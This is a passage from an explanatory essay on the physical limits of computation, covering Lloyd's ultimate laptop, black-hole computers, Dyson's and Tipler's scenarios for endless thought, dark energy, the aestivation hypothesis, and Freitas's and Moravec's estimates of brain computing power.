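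A society of such brains would be even more spread out. A group becomes a black hole if it fits inside the Schwarzschild radius of its total mass. Yudkowsky asked about a population with the mass of a galaxy. If that mass is a trillion Suns, the radius is 0.31 light years, and a message would take at least seven and a half months to cross the group, long enough for a brain to take 4 × 10²⁸ steps. He suspected a result like this, and wrote that the future might hold "individuals far more alone than we ever were."

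## A one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics

The Extropians usually began with a material, such as diamond or neutronium, and worked out how well it might compute. In a 1999 preprint, which *Nature* published the following year, Lloyd, who studies quantum computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fixed only a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He then looked for the most computation that any material within those limits could perform. He called this machine the "ultimate laptop".

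### Why the ultimate laptop is a fireball

The speed takes one line to calculate. A kilogram has a rest energy of 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the Margolus-Levitin bound allows

4E/h = 4 × 8.99 × 10¹⁶/(6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

operations a second, or half as many in a long sequence of different states.

The number of bits the machine can store is the greatest possible entropy of its contents divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated this maximum by supposing that the whole kilogram had turned into thermal radiation. The energy of such radiation in a volume V is 4σT⁴V/c, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, the constant that also gives the heat radiated by a warm surface. Solving for the temperature gives

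T⁴ = Ec/(4σV) = (8.99 × 10¹⁶ × 3.00 × 10⁸)/(4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻³) = 1.19 × 10³⁵,

so T is 590 million kelvins. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

This estimate includes only photons. At such temperatures other particles would also appear, but they would change it very little. The entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle, so ten thousand times as many kinds would give ten times the memory.

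Lloyd rounds the temperature to a billion degrees and compares the machine to a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang. While it computes, though, every photon has to be in exactly the state that the program requires, so the machine looks like hot plasma only to an observer who doesn't know the program. Lloyd assumes that its operators have complete control over these states, which he admits would be difficult to achieve.

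Making and holding the fireball would be difficult too. No one has observed protons and neutrons turning into radiation except when they meet antimatter. Lloyd sets this problem aside, arguing that a black hole could form and evaporate inside the machine, which would not preserve the number of protons and neutrons. The walls would also have to withstand the radiation's pressure, which is a third of its energy per cubic metre, or 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals. That is 15 million times the pressure the laser experiment applied to diamond.

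### Errors and heat

If the operations are divided evenly among the bits, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre box, so each bit flips more than eight billion times before a signal arrives from the far side. Sandberg's delay ratio for Zeus was only seven times larger, although Zeus is a ball wider than the Earth. The ultimate laptop is therefore extremely parallel and, like Zeus, best suited to problems that divide into many separate pieces.

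The computer's surface area limits how quickly data can get in and out. A one-litre cube has a surface area of 0.06 square metres and, at 590 million kelvins, radiates 4.0 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun. At an energy of kT ln 2 per bit, this radiation carries away 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second. The computer could therefore empty its memory in the time light takes to cross it. However, it would perform over seven billion operations for every bit that left.

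Correcting an error erases a bit, which the computer must expel through the same surface, so no more than about one operation in seven billion can go wrong. More generally, Lloyd showed that the highest tolerable error rate is roughly one divided by the delay ratio. A machine can clear its memory about once per crossing, so it can tolerate about one error per bit in that time, however often the bit flips.

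Even at this error rate, the laptop would need as much power as the Sun emits and would replace its entire rest energy every fifth of a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run far below the maximum speed. How far below depends on the cooling. If the heat had to leave through a casing at 1,000 kelvins, the box could radiate only 3,400 watts and erase 3.6 × 10²³ bits a second, so at full speed it could tolerate at most one error in 10²⁷ operations.

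### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd thought the memory limit would be easier to approach than the speed limit. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If every nucleus stored a bit, as in the small quantum computers of the time, and the logic operations used the electrical forces between particles, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

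This machine has two million times less memory than the fireball and is 50 billion times slower. It is slower because so little of its energy takes part in the computation. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, 10⁴⁰ operations a second need only 1.7 million joules, roughly the food energy in 100 grams of sugar.

Heat is still a serious problem. At room temperature, a one-litre cube radiates 28 watts, enough to remove the heat from erasing at most 10²² bits a second, so only one operation in 10¹⁸ could erase a bit. Pumped coolant might raise that fraction by a factor of several thousand.

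Getting data in and out would also be slow. At a trillion bits a second, Lloyd wrote, a computer with 10²³ bits would take about 10,000 years to read and write its whole memory in sequence, though dividing the numbers gives about 3,200 years for one pass. At the same rate, reading and writing the fireball's memory would take 50 times the age of the universe. A computer this dense would need a vast number of parallel connections.

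As an example of computing at higher energies, Lloyd considered the collision of two atomic nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The collision lasts about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, long enough for around 10⁴ operations on 10⁴ bits. Physicists could "program" it by choosing the speeds and internal states of the nuclei, but it would calculate only the outcome of their collision.

### Squeezing the laptop into a black hole

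A designer could speed up a chain of thought by making the laptop smaller. Its energy stays the same, so it still performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but it has fewer bits and each one flips more often. Signals also travel a shorter distance.

Shrinking a ball of radiation helps surprisingly little. The number of bits falls as the ¾ power of the width, so each bit flips faster by the same factor, while the crossing time falls in proportion to the width. The delay ratio therefore falls only as the fourth root of the width, so making the machine 10,000 times narrower cuts the ratio by a factor of ten. If the formula for radiation held at every size, a kilogram about to collapse would have about 10¹² bits and a delay ratio of 4,000.

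When the kilogram becomes a black hole, its radius is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. It then reaches the Bekenstein bound and can hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits (about 5,000 terabytes), tens of thousands of times more than the radiation could hold at that size. Fully explaining the extra states would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have.

| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second | Flips per bit per second | Delay ratio |
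|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| Radiation, one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ | 0.14 |

The delay ratio of the black hole follows from the two bounds. The time to cross a sphere is 2R/c, and the greatest number of flips per bit is 4E/h divided by the number of bits. Putting in the Bekenstein bound for the number of bits gives

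S = (2R/c) × (4E/h) × ħc ln 2/(2πER) = 2 ln 2/π² = 0.14.

R and E cancel, so the result is the same for a black hole of any size. Anything else holds fewer bits than the Bekenstein bound, so its delay ratio at full speed is higher. Lloyd sends the signal halfway around the hole's edge instead of straight across and gets 0.22.

Each bit in the black hole can thus receive a signal from every other bit before it next flips. Lloyd calls this computation serial because the whole machine works through one chain of steps. The black hole is the only design so far in which packing matter more tightly eliminates the delay problem.

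Black holes lose energy through Hawking radiation, a faint glow that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black-hole computer would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and could perform 10³² operations on its 10¹⁶ bits. In that time it would release all its energy, equivalent to about 21 million tonnes of TNT.

### Getting an answer out

In Hawking's original calculation, a black hole's radiation was completely random and revealed nothing about what had fallen in. If that were right, a black hole could compute, but nobody could learn the result. The result can come out only if evaporation preserves information, so that two holes made from different starting states leave behind different radiation, however scrambled that radiation is. Most physicists now expect evaporation to preserve information, but nobody has observed a black hole evaporating.

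"Black Hole Computers", a 2004 *Scientific American* article by Lloyd and the physicist Jack Ng, described one way the information might escape. Hawking radiation forms in pairs of linked particles, one of which flies off while the other falls in. Gary Horowitz and Juan Maldacena had proposed that when the falling particle meets the original matter at the centre of the hole, the encounter acts like a measurement. The link between the pair would then transfer the matter's information to the particle outside. No experiment can reach the conditions this proposal describes.

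If information does escape, a user would program the hole by choosing the exact state of the matter that forms it, and read the answer from the radiation. In Reilly and Lloyd's account, the radiation from the first half of the hole's life would look random. The user could begin to extract the answer only after that, by measuring all the radiation emitted so far together. This measurement might be an enormous computation. They cite work by Daniel Harlow, Patrick Hayden and Scott Aaronson which suggests that a black hole scrambles information much as a strong code does. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone would program a hole or decode its result.

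Errors are a further obstacle because bits can leave a black hole only as Hawking radiation, which takes the hole's whole lifetime. The one-kilogram hole performs 10³² operations in that time and can get rid of only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, so fewer than one operation in 10¹⁵ can go wrong. By Lloyd's 1999 rule, a machine with a delay ratio below 1 could tolerate an error at almost every step, but only if its bits could leave as fast as they flipped. The limit is stricter for larger holes, since the number of operations in a hole's lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass and its memory only with the square. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that error correction looks physically intractable even for very small black holes.

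### Counting free energy

This argument comes from a broader proposal by Reilly and Lloyd for measuring the resources a computation uses. Computer scientists usually count a program's steps and its memory separately. Reilly and Lloyd replace the number of steps with the Margolus-Levitin limit multiplied by the running time, and the memory with the number of blank, non-random bits available to the machine. Correcting errors uses up blank bits at every stage, so the two quantities grow together in any real machine. Reilly and Lloyd therefore combine them into one measure, free energy, which is the energy available to do work. A black hole's free energy is exactly half its total energy.

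They also apply the measure to living things. A human body uses about 100 watts, which is enough power for 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second if each operation makes or breaks one molecular bond. They estimate that all the world's electronic computers perform about as many. But most of that chemistry keeps cells alive and continues during sleep, so the total is a poor measure of how much a person can think.

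Training a large language model takes megawatts, about 10⁵ times the brain's 20 watts. Reilly and Lloyd see this as a sign that digital designs have basic limitations. The comparison is uneven, because it sets the power needed to train a model against the power needed to run a brain.

### Farms of small black holes

Dvali and Osmanov (2023) are more optimistic about black holes as computers. In *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, they argue that any sufficiently advanced civilisation will end up using them, because nothing else of the same size can store as much information. They consider possible rivals called saturons, objects made of other particles that also store as much information as quantum theory permits for the forces that bind them. Saturons might exist in clouds of cold atoms, but repeatedly increasing a saturon's capacity would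 eventually turn it into a black hole.

They write that a black hole with the mass of a human brain, which they take to be one kilogram, has a million times the brain's memory. This implies that a brain holds about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits, or five gigabytes. If a human mind holds 10¹⁵ bits, as Moravec estimates, the black hole would have only about 40 times as much memory.

A black hole can hold more information than anything else its size, but a small one holds less than ordinary matter of the same mass. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per nucleus holds over 200 million times as much as a one-kilogram black hole. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so it overtakes ordinary matter at about 260,000 tonnes. A civilisation with plenty of room would have little reason to use a smaller black hole as memory.

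Dvali and Osmanov's model also implies a much slower computer than Lloyd's, though they don't make the comparison themselves. Lloyd divides the hole's entire energy among its bits, which gives each bit about 2 joules and lets it flip every 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds. Dvali and Osmanov treat the hole as a dense cloud of gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. In their model, the two states of each bit differ in energy by only 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. With so small a difference, a bit needs about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to change or be read, which is roughly the hole's lifetime. If they are right, a one-kilogram hole has time for about one operation per bit, or 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ in all, instead of Lloyd's 10³². No experiment can yet show which model is right.

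The time needed to read information from a black hole grows with the cube of its mass, so Dvali and Osmanov expect builders to prefer many small holes to a few large ones. Doubling a hole's mass quadruples its memory but makes reading it take eight times as long, while adding a second hole of the original mass doubles the memory with no extra delay. They calculate that a hole that gives an answer within a second would have a mass of about 1,200 tonnes. Making one would take as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a week.

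Making the black holes is harder than supplying the energy. A star can collapse under its own weight, but a small amount of matter resists being crushed, so the builders would have to smash particles together. Even the one-kilogram black hole would need about 4 × 10²² times the energy of a proton collision at the Large Hadron Collider, concentrated in a region far smaller than a proton.

Dvali and Osmanov suggest that astronomers could look for such machines. A black hole that lasts one second would emit neutrinos with energies of around 48 trillion electronvolts. The IceCube detector already records neutrinos at these energies, but natural sources can also produce them.

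### Does speed need energy?

The speed figures for all these machines are based on the assumption that each logical operation takes the computer to a new, fully distinct state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer for which this assumption is false.

Jordan's machine has a list of G logic gates to apply and a clock, which is a row of quantum bits with a single 1 among the 0s. The 1 can hop along the row, and each hop forward applies the next gate. In quantum mechanics the 1 does not need a definite position, and Jordan starts it as a broad wave spread over about G positions. He also pads both ends of the list with dummy gates, which do nothing, so that the wave covers only dummy gates when it starts and mostly dummy gates when it finishes.

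As the wave slides along the row, it applies all G gates but moves only a few times its own width. The machine reaches a distinct state only when the wave no longer overlaps its earlier position, so it passes through about three distinct states whether the list has a thousand gates or a trillion. Broad waves also have very little energy, so the number of gates per second per joule grows in proportion to G, without limit.

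The time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the gates always act in the right order. The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds, because the machine takes as long as the theorem requires to reach each distinct state. However, it can complete more than one operation in that time, and it was a mistake to assume otherwise.

Jordan's design does not make computers arbitrarily fast. If the forces between its bits have a fixed strength, a longer list of gates lowers the energy the machine needs but doesn't raise its speed. Making the machine faster at a fixed energy requires stronger forces as the list gets longer. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this. The simplest clock needs a bit for every gate. A clock can use fewer bits, but then more bits have to interact at once. Jordan also knew of no proof that such a low-energy machine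 could be protected from noise.

Reilly and Lloyd still treat the theorem as a cap on the number of logical operations. That cap holds for a machine that must reach a distinct, readable state at every step, as ordinary computers do. Jordan suggests that other machines could be limited by how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them.

Lloyd's laptop can be tested this way. With 2.1 × 10³¹ bits in a litre, neighbouring bits are 3.6 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, and light crosses that gap in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If each operation needs a signal between two neighbours, the machine can perform at most 9 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, less than twice Lloyd's figure. His speed limit for the fireball therefore still holds, though for a different reason. For the kilogram of ordinary matter, the same method allows 3 × 10⁴² operations a second, about 300 times his 10⁴⁰, so his figure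 is better read as an estimate for familiar hardware than as a limit set by physics. Jordan doubts that the method works for the black hole, because the idea of neighbouring positions may break down where quantum gravity is strong.

### What the Bekenstein bound limits

A different challenge to the memory limits concerns what Bekenstein's formula covers. The formula limits entropy, and physicists often assume it therefore limits information of every kind. Hayden and Wang (2023) tested this assumption in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* by calculating how much information one person could send to another.

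In Hayden and Wang's model, the sender, Alice, is at rest and can use all of space. The receiver, Bob, accelerates at a constant rate, so signals from part of space never reach him. Quantum theory predicts that he also sees a faint thermal glow, called Unruh radiation, which adds noise. Alice sends a message by creating one particle, chosen from several species, and Bob tries to identify it. Hayden and Wang calculated how much he can learn and compared it with the Bekenstein bound set by his region and the energy he receives.

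Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. When the noise was strongest, Alice could send only about 0.6 bits per particle, however many species she had to choose from. But a weaker resource called the zero-bit broke the bound. Zero-bits let Bob pick any one possible message and test whether it matches Alice's, but not read out her whole message. The number of zero-bits Alice could send kept growing as the number of species increased, even with the strongest noise.

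The violation is small for the particles we know. Dvali and Osmanov count about 100 species, including the different polarisations of each. If all of them behaved like those in the model, Alice could send about seven zero-bits per particle at the highest noise. The model also uses idealised waves that are not well-behaved at the edge of Bob's region. Hayden and Wang expect the result to hold for more realistic waves but have not proved it.

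They also found that restricting both Alice and Bob to limited regions that overlap in a strip of width L restores the bound for zero-bits. The limit is then proportional to L times the energy Alice puts in. Restricting Alice alone is not enough, because Bob can then learn more by measuring across all of space.

The ultimate laptop is closer to the case in which both writing and reading are restricted, since it writes and reads its memory inside the same litre. Lloyd's figure of 2.1 × 10³¹ bits also doesn't depend on the Bekenstein bound, because he counted the states of radiation directly. Under Hayden and Wang's formula, a memory with a fixed number of quantum bits can supply at most two zero-bits per quantum bit, so zero-bits could at most double Lloyd's total.

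## Minds at the end of the universe

Every machine described so far has a limited supply of energy, so it must eventually stop. Two physicists asked whether thought could continue forever in the universe as a whole. Freeman Dyson, who proposed the swarm of collectors around a star, imagined a universe that expands and cools forever, where life makes a fixed store of energy last by thinking ever more slowly. Frank Tipler of Tulane University imagined a collapsing universe, where the energy supply grows without limit and life thinks ever faster.

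### Slowing down forever

In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. He then proposed that if a creature were copied with all its energies reduced by some factor, and the copy were put in surroundings colder by the same factor, it would have the same experiences as the original, but more slowly by that factor. This scaling rule fits quantum mechanics, in which lower energies mean slower changes, but Dyson knew of no way to test it.

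Under this rule, a creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast. Each thought produces the same amount of entropy, but getting rid of it takes half as much energy, so the creature uses a quarter of the power and gets twice as much thought from each joule.

Waste heat limits this saving. The heat a creature produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most heat a given number of electrons can radiate falls with the cube. Below some temperature, the creature can't cool itself. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as the Earth's living things, the minimum is 10⁻²¹ kelvins by Dyson's formula. A society that stayed at any fixed temperature would run out of energy.

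Dyson's solution was hibernation. The society sleeps for longer and longer periods while its radiators keep working. If it is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to its temperature T, its average rate of thought is proportional to T² and its average power to T³. Let the temperature fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Then

total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt and total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−9/8) dt.

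The first integral grows without limit, in proportion to the fourth root of t. The second stays finite because the power falls faster than 1/t. When the universe is 16 times its present age, a society that started at 300 kelvins would be at 106 kelvins and awake 35 percent of the time.

For a society as complex as humanity, the total energy is 6 × 10³⁰ joules. Dyson compared this with eight hours of the Sun's output, though dividing it by the Sun's luminosity gives about four hours.

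A society that lives forever must also keep expanding its memory or erase its past to make room for new experiences. Dyson suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, observers could measure the angle to more decimal places, so the memory's capacity would grow with the logarithm of time.

He also assumed that protons never decay. If they do, all matter eventually turns into radiation and leaves nothing to build a mind from.

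### Speeding up to the end

Dyson also considered a collapsing universe but rejected it. The background radiation would heat up as space shrank, forcing life to run hotter. He calculated that an infinite amount of thought would then need infinite energy.

Tipler argued that a collapse of the universe could supply it. He told the science writer John Horgan that Dyson's paper had inspired him (Horgan, 2024, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*). He set out the theory in his 1994 book *The Physics of Immortality* and called the final state the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

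The energy comes from gravity. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) explains that a closed universe, which is finite in size and curves back on itself, has a total energy of exactly zero. Its gravitational energy is negative and balances all its other energy. As the universe shrinks, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the energy available for other uses can rise without limit.

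Life could use this energy if the collapse were uneven. In *Anyone for eternity*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, the philosopher John Leslie compares Tipler's universe to a wobbling jelly whose direction of greatest compression keeps changing. Space heats up more in the directions that shrink faster, and engines can run on the temperature difference.

The unevenness also matters for another reason, which a rough calculation shows. The Margolus-Levitin limit makes the maximum number of operations per second proportional to the energy. If τ is the time left before the end, the energy of a universe full of radiation rises as 1/√τ in an even collapse, and the number of operations still to come is finite. In a very uneven collapse, the energy of the uneven motion rises as 1/τ, so the number of operations between τ₁ and τ₂ is proportional to ln(τ₁/τ₂). Life can then perform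 the same number of operations each time the remaining time halves, and because there are infinitely many halvings, the total is infinite. Life would run faster and faster, and would experience the finite time left as endless.

Dyson's society gets unlimited thought from finite energy by using unlimited time. Tipler's gets it from finite time by using unlimited energy.

Tipler's minds also have to stay in contact. In most collapsing universes, distant regions lose contact before the end because light no longer has time to travel between them. Tipler's 1986 paper, *Cosmological Limits on Computation*, argues that infinite computation requires a closed universe in which every region stays in contact to the end. Such universes are vanishingly rare among possible universes. His 2007 paper, *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*, proposes that life steers the collapse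 to keep the regions in contact, which takes infinitely many separate adjustments.

The physics of the last moments is unknown. Tipler told Horgan that almost all the computation would happen after the universe had become smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects to change the nature of space. Atoms and nuclei would have broken up long before then, and nobody knows what could replace them as parts of a computer. Tipler relies on a version of quantum gravity from the 1960s that no experiment has tested at such densities. Starting with ten billion years left, the remaining time halves only about 200 times before it reaches the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Known physics therefore covers at most about 200 of the infinitely many halvings that the theory needs.

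### Why the theory appealed to transhumanists

Life can grow forever in Tipler's future, whereas in Dyson's it must keep conserving energy. The Christian Transhumanism Wiki's *Omega Point Theory* describes a future in which life continues forever, gains control of all matter and energy, and has ever more power available. This resembles the Extropians' argument for superminds, except that Tipler's theory puts no limit on growth.

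According to the wiki, the theory also holds that complete information about the history of the universe would become available near the end, and that life could use it to recreate everyone who had ever lived. Someone who believes that a person is a pattern that can run on any hardware would consider an exact simulation to be that person. The physicist David Deutsch gave the theory some scientific respectability by endorsing its physics in *The Fabric of Reality*, though he rejected its religious interpretation.

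### An expansion that speeds up

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were dimmer than expected, and concluded that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out. If so, the universe will never collapse, and Tipler's scenario can't begin.

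A cosmological constant also defeats Dyson's scheme. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that it creates a horizon, about 18 billion light years away by their estimate, beyond which no new information can reach an observer. The horizon gives off faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A society can't cool below this temperature without spending energy on refrigeration, so erasing each bit takes a fixed minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy allows only a finite amount of thought.

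That amount could still be enormous. At the minimum temperature, one second of experience for a society as complex as humanity would take at least 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. If the society could use only that minimum, Dyson's 6 × 10³⁰ joules would support 2 × 10⁵⁰ seconds of experience.

The horizon also isolates civilisations. Krauss and Starkman calculate that light from outside our local group of galaxy clusters will be stretched by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. In just over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from outside will have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon.

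In 1999, Ćirković and Bostrom used the new measurements in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* to test a claim from an earlier book by Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow that intelligent information processing, once it exists, will never die out. They concluded that the claim is false within any single universe that has a positive cosmological constant. The only escape they found was travel to another universe, perhaps through a wormhole. But they asked why, if such journeys are possible, no far older civilisation from elsewhere has arrived here.

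Some Extropians looked for a similar escape. In 2001, three years after the discovery, one asked whether engineers could make a small region collapse the way Tipler described, even if the whole universe didn't. *Re: Tipler's Conjectures* replied that strong theorems seemed to rule this out within our universe, but that someone might create a new universe designed to collapse that way.

Tipler kept his theory. He told Horgan that his main mistake was expecting the acceleration during the universe's collapse instead of its expansion, and that future life will be able to control the acceleration. He also claims to have proved that the universe must end. If it lasted forever, he argues, black holes would evaporate completely and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. The proof fails if evaporation preserves information, as most physicists now expect.

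### Objections that do not need dark energy

Krauss and Starkman also argued that life would be finite in any universe that expands forever. Matter spreads out faster than machines can gather it. A black hole could sweep up unlimited radiation only if it started with roughly ten thousand times the mass of the visible universe. This doesn't directly undermine Dyson's plan, which needs only a finite store of energy, but their other objections do.

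A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy while the society sleeps. Any clock made of a finite number of parts will eventually fail when nobody is awake to repair it. Cooling also gets harder. The society would receive only a finite number of background photons in all of future time, so it would eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings.

The most general objection is that a finite system with finite energy has a limited number of distinguishable states, so an endless series of thoughts must eventually repeat. Erasing old memories makes room for new ones, but each erasure releases heat and leaves the system with less energy. To keep erasing memories forever, the system would need infinitely many energy levels, which Krauss and Starkman say no finite system has.

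*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson answered by replacing digital computers with analog ones, such as his memory made of stars, which use continuously varying quantities. This reply is reasonable if the system can keep growing, since the Bekenstein bound allows a fixed amount of energy to hold more information in a larger region. But nobody has designed such a mind, and a horizon would stop the growth. The same work says Dyson's scenario fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

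### Dark energy in 2025 and 2026

Astronomers are no longer sure that dark energy is constant. In March 2025 the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. When the team combined its map with measurements of the cosmic background radiation and exploding stars, changing dark energy fitted the data better than constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars it used. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery.

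Later that year, the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, recalibrated the catalogue behind the strongest result, lowering its significance from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. In January 2026 the survey published its analysis of six years of galaxy positions and shapes, which changing dark energy fitted no better than constant dark energy. Whether dark energy changes was still unsettled in early 2026.

Even if dark energy is weakening, its future is uncertain because the measurements cover only the past. It could level off at a positive value, and the universe would still have a minimum temperature. It could also fade to nothing, which would help Dyson's proposal by letting the universe cool without limit. To remove the horizon as well, the density of dark energy would have to fall at least as fast as the inverse square of the distance between galaxies. Even then, the proposal would still face the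 problems of failing clocks and finite memory.

Dark energy could also become negative and pull the universe back together. In 2025 the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model of this kind to the new data and found a final collapse about 20 billion years from now. Tipler's scenario needs a collapse, but this one would probably come too soon. Measurements show that space is flat to within a few tenths of a percent, so if the universe is closed, its farthest point must be several hundred billion light years away at today's scale. A signal sent now could cover only a few tens of billions of light years before the end, so life from one planet could not take control of the whole universe in time.

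### Waiting for a colder sky

A civilisation with finite energy might get more thought from it by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, noted that the Landauer limit falls with temperature, and that in about 1.4 trillion years the sky will have cooled from 3 kelvins to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. They suggested that astronomers may see no sign of aliens because early civilisations have claimed their territory and are now aestivating, or lying dormant until the universe cools.

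The full gain would be very hard to achieve. At the final temperature, a computer the size of a galactic supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, so further cooling does little to prevent them. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that what they call a more realistic design, running at that temperature, could perform 10⁹³ erasures using the energy in a supercluster's ordinary matter. The same energy would allow about 6 × 10⁸⁴ at today's 3 kelvins, so the gain is a factor of about 300 million.

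Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait even for that. Any system that is not yet in equilibrium can absorb unwanted entropy, but they say the argument for waiting treats the sky as the only place to put it. The useful resource is negentropy, the difference between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of memory, whenever it is used.

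An ideal engine running between a kilogram of water at 350 kelvins and another at 290 can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting entropy into the water until both reach 320 kelvins. The water's entropy rises by 4,190 × ln(320²/(350 × 290)), or 37 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 4 × 10²⁴ bits regardless of the temperature of the sky.

A civilisation gains from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. The sky is then the only colder place left, and the civilisation can erase more bits as the sky cools. Bennett and colleagues suggest that even then it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box and use this as a new reservoir. They caution that their model, like the one they criticise, leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe.

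This argument reverses the prediction about aliens. Stars that shine into empty space use up negentropy that nobody can recover, so a civilisation that wanted to conserve it would take control of stars as early as possible, and astronomers could look for signs of this.

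## From computing power to intelligence

Dyson and Tipler measured thought by the number of bits a mind processes, and the Extropians usually measured it by operations per second. Neither measure depends on what a machine does with its operations. A computer that used 10⁵⁰ operations a second to count upwards would be very fast, but it would not be thinking. Two writers tried to solve this problem by measuring brains and computers on a single scale.

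### Bits per second per kilogram

Robert Freitas, who later worked on nanotechnology, proposed a "sentience quotient" in *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984), a magazine article about alien minds. The formula is

SQ = log₁₀(I/M),

where I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as many bits per second from the same mass. The worst brain Freitas could imagine was a single neuron as heavy as the universe that took the age of the universe to process one bit, which gives −70. Bremermann's limit puts the top of the scale at +50.

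| Thinker | SQ |
|---|---|
| Most plants | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | +1 |
| Apple II home computer | +5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | about +9 |
| Human neuron | +13 |
| Superconducting logic gates | +23 |
| Bremermann's limit | +50 |

The human score assumes that a neuron weighs 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits a second. A whole brain gets the same score as one of its neurons, because its processing rate and mass increase in proportion. Freitas noted that honeybees also score about the same as people. The quotient therefore measures only how efficiently matter processes information. An AI processor card that weighs a kilogram or two and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about +16, which means it processes about a thousand times as many bits per second per kilogram as a neuron. Freitas conceded that a small or badly programmed brain with a high SQ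 "could still be very stupid."

In his earlier book *Xenology*, Freitas supposed that a new kind of awareness appears each time the quotient rises by about ten points. He named six kinds, from "reactivity" and "consciousness" up to "universality", but said he chose six mainly for convenience. The only such step anyone has observed is from plants to animals with brains, and these two groups also differ in many other ways. The human score was also uncertain. *Sentience Quotient*, an e-mail to the Extropians list, quotes a value of about 10 from the book, a thousand times lower than the 1984 figure.

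### The brain in MIPS

Moravec wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. His answer in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) was 10⁸ MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

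10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying his figure for the retina by 100,000, because he took the brain to be that many times as large. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Simulating every neuron would take much more computing power. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons.

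The weakest step is the scaling from retina to brain. The retina's area is about 11 square centimetres, but Moravec thought it was less than a centimetre square. With his figure of half a millimetre for the retina's thickness, the brain has only about 2,700 times the retina's volume, and the same method gives about 3 million MIPS for the brain.

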